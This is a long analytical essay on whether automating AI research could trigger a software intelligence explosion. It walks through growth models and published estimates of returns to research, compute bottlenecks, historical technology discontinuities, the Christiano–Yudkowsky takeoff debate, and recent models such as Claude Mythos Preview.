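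Cunningham and colleagues compared the two effects using public data from before METR's November findings. They calculated that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared was about 9%, although it had been rising. In a July note on the same work, METR (2026) says that the calibration is very loose and that the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link.

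*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds in a simple model that progress can be fast even while the feedback remains below such a threshold. A doubled pace alone therefore isn't evidence of compounding. A growing effect per point of capability would be better evidence, and Lifland and colleagues infer that software research uplift has recently been rising by a larger factor with each point. They also report that a simple model by Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year. Davidson's model assumes that improvements in AI software can sustain the acceleration, so it can't support that assumption.

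Even strong compounding could stop early if AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI helps researchers improve only one. By Amdahl's law, even cutting that process's compute to zero would at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates and then stalls because of the part AI can't improve. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

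According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress at Anthropic from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The finding makes further acceleration more plausible in the near term. It is weaker evidence about a year of compounding, during which labour uplift would have to go far beyond anything METR could observe. For overall progress to go from 2 to 8 times the unaided rate, algorithms would have to improve at 11.5 times their unaided rate. With equal exponents and no extra experiment compute, that requires a labour uplift of about 130, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is more than four times the highest uplift at which Redwood Research trusts its formula.

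## Deciding whether the feedback runs away

Once AI can do all the work of AI research, better software also enlarges the research workforce, because the same computers can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. Those researchers improve the software again, which enlarges the workforce further. Progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce grows faster than new improvements become harder to find. Accelerating progress of this kind on a fixed stock of computers is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

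### The growth model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the condition with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, the second needs three papers, which the two researchers write in a month and a half. Each further doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into the first eight months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

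Improvements get harder to find whether or not progress accelerates. Each doubling also doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates as long as the next doubling takes less than twice as much work.

Most of the research on this question uses a more general model, borrowed from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ gives the effect of having more researchers at once. Economists usually assume that it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β, which here is unrelated to coding's share of the work, gives the rate at which improvements get harder to find. The *returns to research*, r = λ/β, are roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, r is about 1.7 in the accelerating case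 and 0.6 in the fading one.

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes three months and that β is 0.5.

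| λ | r | Time for 2 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.8 months | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 months | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.2 months | 3.5 years | 10.4 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Even with r at 0.8, that takes only three and a half years, so progress can be very fast for a while without running away. In a similar example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, yet software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

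The table also shows that r has little effect on when human-level AI will arrive. If human-level AI is two doublings beyond the full automation of AI research, changing r from 0.8 to 1.2 brings it forward by less than two weeks. For AI twenty doublings further on, the same change brings the date forward by more than seven years. The date of full automation depends mainly on how far away it is and how much partial automation speeds up research. An estimate of r is therefore most useful for predicting what happens afterwards.

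### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues show that, when both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year while research effort triples, r is ln 3.5 / ln 3, or 1.14.

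Based on public figures, r could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.3. This range comes from the earlier figures of 3-fold to 10-fold for yearly efficiency gains and 3.3-fold for growth in AI chips, along with staff growth of 2-fold to 3-fold a year at the leading companies.

Epoch AI estimated r more carefully for several kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of researchers in a field. Forethought reports the results.

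| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Computer vision is the closest of these to today's leading AI systems, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that r is at least as high for language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Ho and Whitfill, with central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1. The evidence therefore favours acceleration but does not rule out deceleration.

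A further problem with all these estimates is that researchers and computing power grew together in the past, so some of the progress credited to research may have depended on larger training runs. If so, r would be lower with hardware held fixed. On the other hand, most estimates leave out gains after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools, and including them would raise r. They also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can operate one.

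### How fast an explosion would be

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but how strongly it accelerates depends on λ − β. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, about the recent doubling time for training efficiency. The pace of progress then increases tenfold in about 17 months.

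However, a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months.

The starting pace may be faster than today's because the AI workforce would be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work, so this is equivalent to 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Forethought guesses that full automation might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two months. It also warns that the first AI systems that can do the work may need far more computing power per task, in which case even ten million of them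 might initially match only a few thousand human experts.

This makes it less surprising that Davidson's simple model, as cited by Lifland and colleagues, gives superintelligence in about a year. Suppose that superintelligence is ten doublings beyond full automation and that λ is 1. To get there in a year, r has to be about 1.6 if the first doubling takes three months, or 1.2 if it takes two months. If the first doubling takes one month, an r of 0.95 is enough, so the feedback doesn't have to run away. But nobody knows how many doublings separate an automated researcher from superintelligence. If there are twenty instead of ten, getting there would take more than two years with an r of 0.95 and a first doubling of one month.

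### Whether computers would limit the research

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Whitfill and Wu ran two analyses of four AI companies, which gave conflicting answers about whether labour can replace compute. They also worked out what each answer implies for an intelligence explosion.

If labour and compute are good substitutes, the condition for runaway feedback is still that r exceeds 1. If they combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, r times labour's exponent must exceed 1. If they are poor substitutes, compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, and progress can accelerate only if improvements become easier to find as software gets better. But then human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

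In the Cobb-Douglas case, r has to be high for the feedback to run away, above 1.8 with Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 on labour. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision is well below this, and only the highest of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates is above it. This comparison treats the historical estimates as returns on researchers and computers together, which seems reasonable because both were growing at the time.

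Whitfill and Wu's two results differ because their analyses measure compute differently. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought far more of it per employee. In the first analysis, this looks like companies substituting compute for labour, with an elasticity of 2.58. The second analysis measures compute by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

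The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If that ratio changed over time, the second analysis could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI, which put 90% of its 2024 research and development compute into experiments and only 10% into final training runs.

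Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from models far smaller than the ones they plan to build. If AI researchers got steadily better at this, they could learn more from the same computers, and computing power would limit them less. Whitfill and Wu's second analysis assumes that the benefit of extrapolation stays fixed.

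Hardware won't stay fixed in practice, either. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the software loop, and the feedback runs away if their combined strength passes the threshold. This could happen even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. The combined loop would be slower, because companies have to make the chips and build the data centres.

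After reviewing the possible bottlenecks with their co-authors, two of the same researchers wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Time to train the next model

The growth model also assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately. But training a leading model can take three months or more, so the toy model's eight months would leave time for fewer than three generations of models.

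Forethought suggests that developers could keep shortening training runs as algorithms become more efficient. But a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model. Developers could also keep improving one model after its initial training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the time around the loop determines what kind of explosion is possible. If each generation takes at least some fixed time, capability can't reach infinity by a finite date, however large the improvements are. For that to happen, the time per generation would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't, growth can still be faster than exponential. In one of Ord's examples, the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of capability, so capability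 grows extremely fast but is finite on every date. The earlier example in which each year's worth of progress added 0.1 to the speedup is of this kind.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, find that adding a fixed delay to the growth model always prevents it from reaching infinity. But growth could still be so fast that the delay would make little practical difference to someone preparing for the consequences. If r is above 1, the number of doublings completed is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. With r at 1.4 and a delay of three months, that number would nearly quadruple every year.

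### An uncertain date of explosion

If we knew r exactly, the growth model would give a single date, because it treats progress as smooth. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each one multiplies the level of software, and they arrive more often on average as software gets better. The condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1, but the date has a probability distribution even when r is known.

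The time until the explosion varies more when improvements are larger and fewer. With Chan and colleagues' central estimates, if each improvement adds 10% to the software level, the explosion comes after 17 months on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 months. If each improvement doubles the level, the average is 19 months and the standard deviation is 7 months.

The forecast also gets no more precise, proportionally, as the explosion approaches. In the second case, the standard deviation is always about 37% of the average time remaining, so with an average of two months left, it is still about three weeks. Even someone who had watched most of an explosion could not predict precisely how long the rest would take.

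Confirming that an explosion was under way would also take a long time. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. It assumes the observer knows the starting pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. With improvements of 10% and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives about 29. By then, about 11 of the expected 17 months would have passed, and improvements would be arriving nearly three times as often as at the start. Real observers would need longer, because they see model releases and benchmark scores instead of individual ideas.

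Uncertainty about r matters even more than chance. If λ − β is 0.39, the smooth version of the model reaches infinity in less than a year and a half, but if it is 0.01, that takes about 54 years. Li and colleagues prove that if values of λ − β just above zero are at all plausible, the average wait for an explosion is infinite, even when one is certain to happen eventually. The average is therefore useless as a forecast here, but the median can still be informative.

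These figures illustrate how the model behaves, and Li and colleagues say they are not forecasts of AI development.

### The infinite population of November 2026

An earlier forecast made with an accelerating curve has just reached its date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates, as Li and colleagues recount. Population on this curve is inversely proportional to the time left before a fixed date, Friday 13 November 2026, when it reaches infinity.

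A hyperbola doubles each time half the remaining time passes. The curve therefore implied that the 1960 population of 3 billion would double by about 1993 and double again by 2010. The population reached 6 billion in about 1999, only a few years late. But by 2010 there were about 7 billion people instead of 12 billion, because birth rates had fallen. More people no longer meant faster growth, so the feedback behind the curve had stopped.

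The curve fitted the past well and was roughly right for another three decades. Someone who had used it in 1960 to predict when population would reach 5 billion would have been close, so forecasts from accelerating curves can be useful even if the curve eventually fails. But it would be a mistake to treat the date at which the curve reaches infinity as the date of an event, because the model must fail before then. A good fit to the past gives little indication of how much earlier it will fail.

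The same applies to AI. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress is ten times as fast as today after 17 months, and if the same series continues, it reaches infinity only two months later. They regard the infinite result as the point where the model breaks down. Any forecast that depends on those last two months therefore uses the least reliable part of the curve.

### Naam's objections

Naam is the most prominent recent critic of the idea that AI is close to runaway self-improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published on 27 September, he argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up the case in four points. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability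 speeds up research by less than the one before. Faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. And there is no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating.

Naam's last point, that there is no sign of acceleration, is no longer reasonable. Less than six weeks after the essay appeared, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) also describes. The size of the increase is uncertain.

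The objection about short pieces of research is also weakening. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI carried out on its own while people gave only broad direction. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. But they add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In any case, this objection is about how soon AI will automate research and has little bearing on what would happen after that.

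The two economic objections are stronger, but rising resource needs alone don't rule out an explosion. Smith also cites work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last. The same happens in the accelerating toy model, where every doubling takes 50% more papers. An explosion is still possible unless these needs rise faster than the AI workforce grows, and most of the published estimates of r suggest that they don't. Garicano and Imas fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is a reason for a higher β, but r could still be above 1.

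Naam's follow-up essay is more directly relevant to r. It argues that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. If agents mostly duplicate each other's work, λ is low. In the case above, λ is 1 and r is about 1.4, so β is 0.72. If λ fell to 0.7 and β stayed the same, r would drop just below 1 and the acceleration would disappear. Estimates based on human researchers may not settle this, because nobody has observed a research field grow as quickly as an AI workforce could.

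Naam's claim that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak is harder to reconcile with the work of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9%. The threshold for runaway feedback is 15%, so the loop would have to be only 1.7 times as strong. Naam credits his model to the Elasticity Institute, and all nine of those economists belong to it, so the disagreement probably comes from the data rather than the theory.

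Different measures of labour uplift can produce a gap of about this size. For Naam to be right, each point would have to raise productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. In METR's survey of technical workers, the estimated value of AI's help rose from 1.3 to 2 in a year. If the index rose by 15 points over that year, the gain was about 2.9% a point, near the top of Naam's range. Estimates by Anthropic's staff rose from 4 to about 12 in six months. At the company's recent pace of 29 points a year, this is nearly 8% a point, close to Cunningham and colleagues' figure. Naam's number is plausible for typical AI users, but it looks too pessimistic for Anthropic, where the feedback matters most, unless its staff greatly overestimate how much AI's help has grown.

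Neither figure reaches 15%, so the public evidence doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself today. But Cunningham and colleagues find the effect per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Naam accepts that he could be wrong. He also expects AI progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, so his argument against a runaway doesn't imply that human-level AI is far away.

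The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes for the opposing view, expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went in about three years from failing at simple addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argues that in both fields AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that many discoveries come from persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields. This is a good reason to expect rapid automation of the parts of AI research that have a clear measure of success. The comparison is weaker for experiments on large models, which are slower and more expensive to check than a proof.

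Even if Patel is right about AI research, the acceleration might not extend to everything people can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback depends only on the narrow abilities. AI could become far better at making training more efficient while its progress in medicine or management still depended on data from those fields, which more efficient training doesn't supply. In that case, a software explosion could begin well before AI reached human level at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the remaining wait would depend on how quickly developers could collect that data.

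## Allowing for a sudden jump in capability

The methods described so far assume that progress follows a smooth curve, even if it accelerates. A sudden jump in capability would depart from that curve. Forecasters who take this possibility seriously have less reason to trust the date a trend gives, but it isn't obvious whether they should expect human-level AI before or after that date.

### What a jump does to a forecast

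A breakthrough could produce human-level AI while the trend still seems far from it. But if human-level AI requires a breakthrough, today's methods could keep improving for decades without reaching it. Allowing for jumps therefore moves probability to both very early and very late dates.

Suppose a forecaster extends a trend and expects human-level AI in 5 to 15 years, with every date in that range equally likely. The forecaster then allows for a 3% chance each year of a breakthrough that leads to human-level AI at once, and a 40% chance that current methods will never get there without one. If F(t) is the trend forecast's probability of arrival within t years, the combined probability is

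P(t) = 1 − 0.97^t × (0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − F(t)))

Here 0.97^t is the chance of no breakthrough in t years, and the part in brackets is the chance that current methods haven't succeeded by then.

| Forecast | Within 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 30 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 10 years |
| Current methods will get there, but a breakthrough could come first | 14% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 8.5 years |
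| Only a breakthrough will get there | 14% | 26% | 37% | 60% | 23 years |
| Combined forecast | 14% | 48% | 75% | 84% | 10.3 years |

The combined median is almost the same as the trend's, but 14% of the probability now falls before year 5 and 25% after year 15, where there was none under the trend alone. The early dates come from the chance of a breakthrough, and the late ones from doubt about current methods. A forecaster who treats a breakthrough only as a possible shortcut will move the date earlier and overlook the chance that human-level AI arrives late.

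### How often technologies have jumped

The 3% in the example is arbitrary, but the history of technology offers some guidance. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of explosives. At each point in a trend, the researchers extrapolated the earlier data linearly or exponentially and calculated how many years ahead of the extrapolation the next point was. They counted anything over ten years as a discontinuity and anything over a hundred as a large one. Grace called a jump "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

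Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. Over the previous thousand years or so, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. Another five events caused robust jumps equal to 10 to 100 years of progress, and 48 more caused jumps that Grace couldn't be confident about because the trends were too noisy or sparse.

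The size of a jump depends on which curve researchers fit to past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of the trend. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing more like a hyperbola. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Similarly, a forecaster who already expects AI progress to accelerate will see fewer developments as jumps.

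Large, robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of 0.1% a year in each trend. Using that rate instead of 3% would give the example only a 0.5% chance of arrival within five years. But such jumps also made up 1.4% of all new data points. If AI sets five records a year and each has a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, the yearly chance is almost 7%. Neither rate applies directly to AI. AI Impacts chose many of its trends because people had suggested they contained jumps, so both rates are probably too high for technology in general. A field that sets records often may also advance in smaller steps. On the other hand, if human-level AI is ten years away, a jump worth ten years of progress, rather than a hundred, would be enough to reach it.

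Four of the ten large events were faster ways of crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range for years, but they couldn't set a record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were around four times as fast as the fastest liner. Long-range missiles later caused a similar jump, and Grace notes that someone who had followed the speed of rockets separately could plausibly have predicted it. A forecaster worried about this kind of surprise should track the abilities that AI needs for a task as well as its success at the whole task.

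Trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, also averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. The two AI trends in the study had no substantial jumps. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier progress in recognising images.

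Jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also raise their estimate of the rate of progress afterwards.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) makes the best-known case for expecting continuous progress. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, so the largest changes should follow changes that are almost as large.

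Competition strengthens the argument. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander explains that if a simple change could make an AI product ten times better, some company would already have made it. Large improvements therefore shouldn't remain available for someone to find all at once. Christiano doesn't consider this conclusive, and at the time of Alexander's essay he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

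In his main reply, made in a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that the precursors have nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so, but being close wasn't enough. He also notes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little new technology compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. An AI with 95% of the necessary ideas might therefore have much less than 95% of the ability, and less than a tenth of the effect on the world.

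His favourite example is human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have far less than a tenth of our technology. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an earlier version of this argument, in which general intelligence is like a machine that becomes "far more powerful once the last gear is added". There were intermediate species, but the transition was still quick by evolutionary standards. Alexander calculates that the seven million years between chimp-like ancestors and modern humans are about the same share of the history of animal evolution as one year is of the history of AI.

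Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at both. AI companies select directly for usefulness, so they should find such changes as they go. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. Its sales soar when it sets one up, but only because it had neglected something obvious. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small change to a brain that made a huge range of abilities possible, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

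Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight, and Grace's results give Christiano's answer some support. Jumps were more common in side features than in the performance people mainly wanted, as Christiano would expect if direct effort makes progress smoother. Nuclear weapons are the counterexample, because heavy investment in a well-understood goal produced one of the largest jumps in the study. Competition can smooth progress only once people know which approach to compete on, and physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, so nobody had spent decades improving earlier atomic bombs.

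AI progress since 2021 has looked more like Christiano's account. Companies have sold a long series of models, most somewhat better than the last, and AI was doing much of their programming well before it reached human level in everything. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, since he expected that people could point to precursors whatever happened, but his argument now depends more on the possibility that some important ingredient is still missing.

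### A kind of AI that nobody has built

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects human-level AI to arrive fairly late but the takeoff to be extremely sudden. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the basis of today's leading systems, will keep improving without ever becoming superintelligent, because they lack a fairly simple learning method that the human brain has. He argues that the method must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome, and powerful because the same brain design produced farming, science and computers. Byrnes guesses that researchers will need "probably 5 to 25 years" to find it, though he stresses that nobody knows.

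After that, he expects progress from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence to take two years at most, and perhaps almost no time. That progress might take 30 person-years of research or less, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario involves millions. He also thinks training a human-level system would take less than a thousandth of the compute used for the leading LLMs of 2022. The takeoff wouldn't depend on AI improving itself, so the returns to research that determine whether a software explosion happens would matter little.

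Byrnes expects such a short transition because an AI that learned more as people do would lack the early usefulness of LLMs. LLMs learn mainly by imitating human writing, which gives them a head start but makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. Without that head start, such an AI would seem worse than existing LLMs for most of its development. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems, so superintelligence would be close.

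A commenter on the essay replied that Christiano's argument also applies to new kinds of AI. In the commenter's view, the first version would probably be inefficient, and developers could combine it with LLMs and run it in the huge data centres they already have. Someone would then automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Byrnes cites AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go, as a system that needed little extra research to go from skilled to superhuman, but the commenter estimates that this step took 30 to 300 times as much compute. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare where they would be very profitable. A reader could therefore agree with him that an ingredient is missing and still expect a takeoff lasting several years.

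AI's mathematical results in 2026 have not changed Byrnes's mind. In the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, a post from July, he notes that mathematicians with the right background can quickly understand these results using concepts they already have. For them, learning a new result is more like hearing a stranger's name than like the years a teenager spends learning advanced mathematics. AlphaZero, by contrast, went beyond centuries of human knowledge of Go in a 72-hour training run. Byrnes thinks LLMs absorb what people have already worked out and improve on it slightly. He still believes they will never match people at figuring things out over long periods, but says he is stating this opinion without defending it.

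If Byrnes is right, benchmark scores, revenue and labour uplift are almost no use for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because they all measure the wrong kind of AI. His view can still be tested. He says, for example, that LLMs will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

His timing also assumes that LLMs will only be helpful tools in the search for the missing method, much like existing programming software. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI has since settled open questions in mathematics, such as the unit distance conjecture in geometry. AI that can do this might also help find a new learning method, so even someone who accepts Byrnes's diagnosis has reason to take dates less than five years away seriously.

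In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander estimates the wait for a new method from the time since the last one. If z years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance that the next takes more than w further years is z/(z + w). This is the Pareto rule with α equal to 1. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind LLMs, nine years ago. The median wait for something equally important is therefore nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

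For a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the rule gives a 36% chance of a wait under 5 years and a 26% chance of a wait over 25 years, the two ends of Byrnes's range. The rule doesn't account for what researchers are working on, but it shows that "LLMs aren't enough" doesn't by itself imply a distant date.

Alexander also doubts that a change of method would interrupt the trend. If LLMs stopped improving, companies would try existing alternatives on the computers they had already built, and progress would probably resume where it had stopped. Reasoning models are the closest recent example of such a change, although they modify LLMs rather than replace them. Their arrival in September 2024 made the trend steeper without an obvious jump. According to Epoch AI, the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a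 year for models without reasoning.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, many people saw it as a sudden leap. It scored nearly six points above the old trend on Anthropic's internal index, equivalent to roughly five months of progress. The lead may have been larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to exploit known weaknesses in software. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

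AI Impacts didn't count jumps of less than ten years, so Mythos Preview fell far short of a discontinuity by that standard. A test that counts only complete successes can make the last few steps look like a leap, and some of the evidence about Mythos Preview came from such a test. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a particular company network, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt.

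Extra spending can have a similar effect. In May 2026, reports of serious weaknesses in software from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to look for them, and Epoch AI couldn't tell how many an earlier model would have found with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor weakness.

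The simplest explanation for the jump is that Mythos Preview is a larger model. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that it should be above the trend because it benefits from its size as well as from the usual improvements over time. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released shortly afterwards, stayed close to the earlier trend. If a new research method had caused the whole jump, Opus 4.7 would probably have risen further above the trend, unless the method came too late for its training.

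It is less clear that Anthropic used an unusual amount of compute for 2026. The company hasn't published the figure, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is close to the industry's long-run trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and Todd also thought AI had probably not helped researchers enough by then to cause a large acceleration. A larger training run probably explains much of the jump, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from that of better methods.

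The next version, Mythos 5, did not bring a second leap when it came out in June. Anthropic reported that the model's AI research ability was on the expected trend line and that its cybersecurity ability was only modestly better than Mythos Preview's. But the company's later unreleased models stayed on a steeper path, which METR did not attribute to training compute.

That steeper path changes a forecast far more than the jump does. In the earlier example of a milestone 60 points away, doubling the index's growth from 15 to 30 points a year cut the wait by two years. A one-time jump of six points would cut it by less than five months.

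## Does gradual progress mean earlier arrival?

A jump saves the time that ordinary progress would have taken to cover the same ground. Gradual progress can also save time, because AI that becomes useful well below human level can help with the rest of the research. Christiano and another AI safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, have both argued for this reason that a gradual takeoff means earlier arrival, for any given difficulty of building human-level AI. *For every choice of AGI difficulty* takes its title from this claim.

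### The claim in numbers

Suppose human-level AI is ten years of unaided progress away, so D = 10. In the gradual case, let the speedup rise exponentially as research advances, from 1 today to 10 at the milestone. Then s(x) = 10^(x/10), and the arrival formula gives

T = ∫₀¹⁰ 10^(−x/10) dx = (10 / ln 10) × (1 − 1/10) ≈ 3.9 years

In the sudden case, AI gives no help until the field has covered nine-tenths of the distance, and then multiplies the pace by 10. The first nine years' worth of progress takes nine years and the last year's worth takes about five weeks, so T is 9.1 years. The gradual case has the same distance and final speedup, but T is more than five years shorter because AI helps throughout.

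Progress becomes fast in the gradual case, even though the speedup never jumps. After three years the field has covered just over half the distance and is moving about three times as fast as at the start, and it covers the rest in another 11 months.

The result depends on when the help begins. If the speedup jumped from 1 to 10 after only a tenth of the distance, human-level AI would arrive in 1.9 years, two years earlier than in the gradual case. A sudden jump leads to earlier arrival than gradual progress whenever it comes before the field has covered about a third of the distance. The claim therefore holds only if "sudden" means that AI gives little help until near the end, which is how *For every choice of AGI difficulty* describes it.

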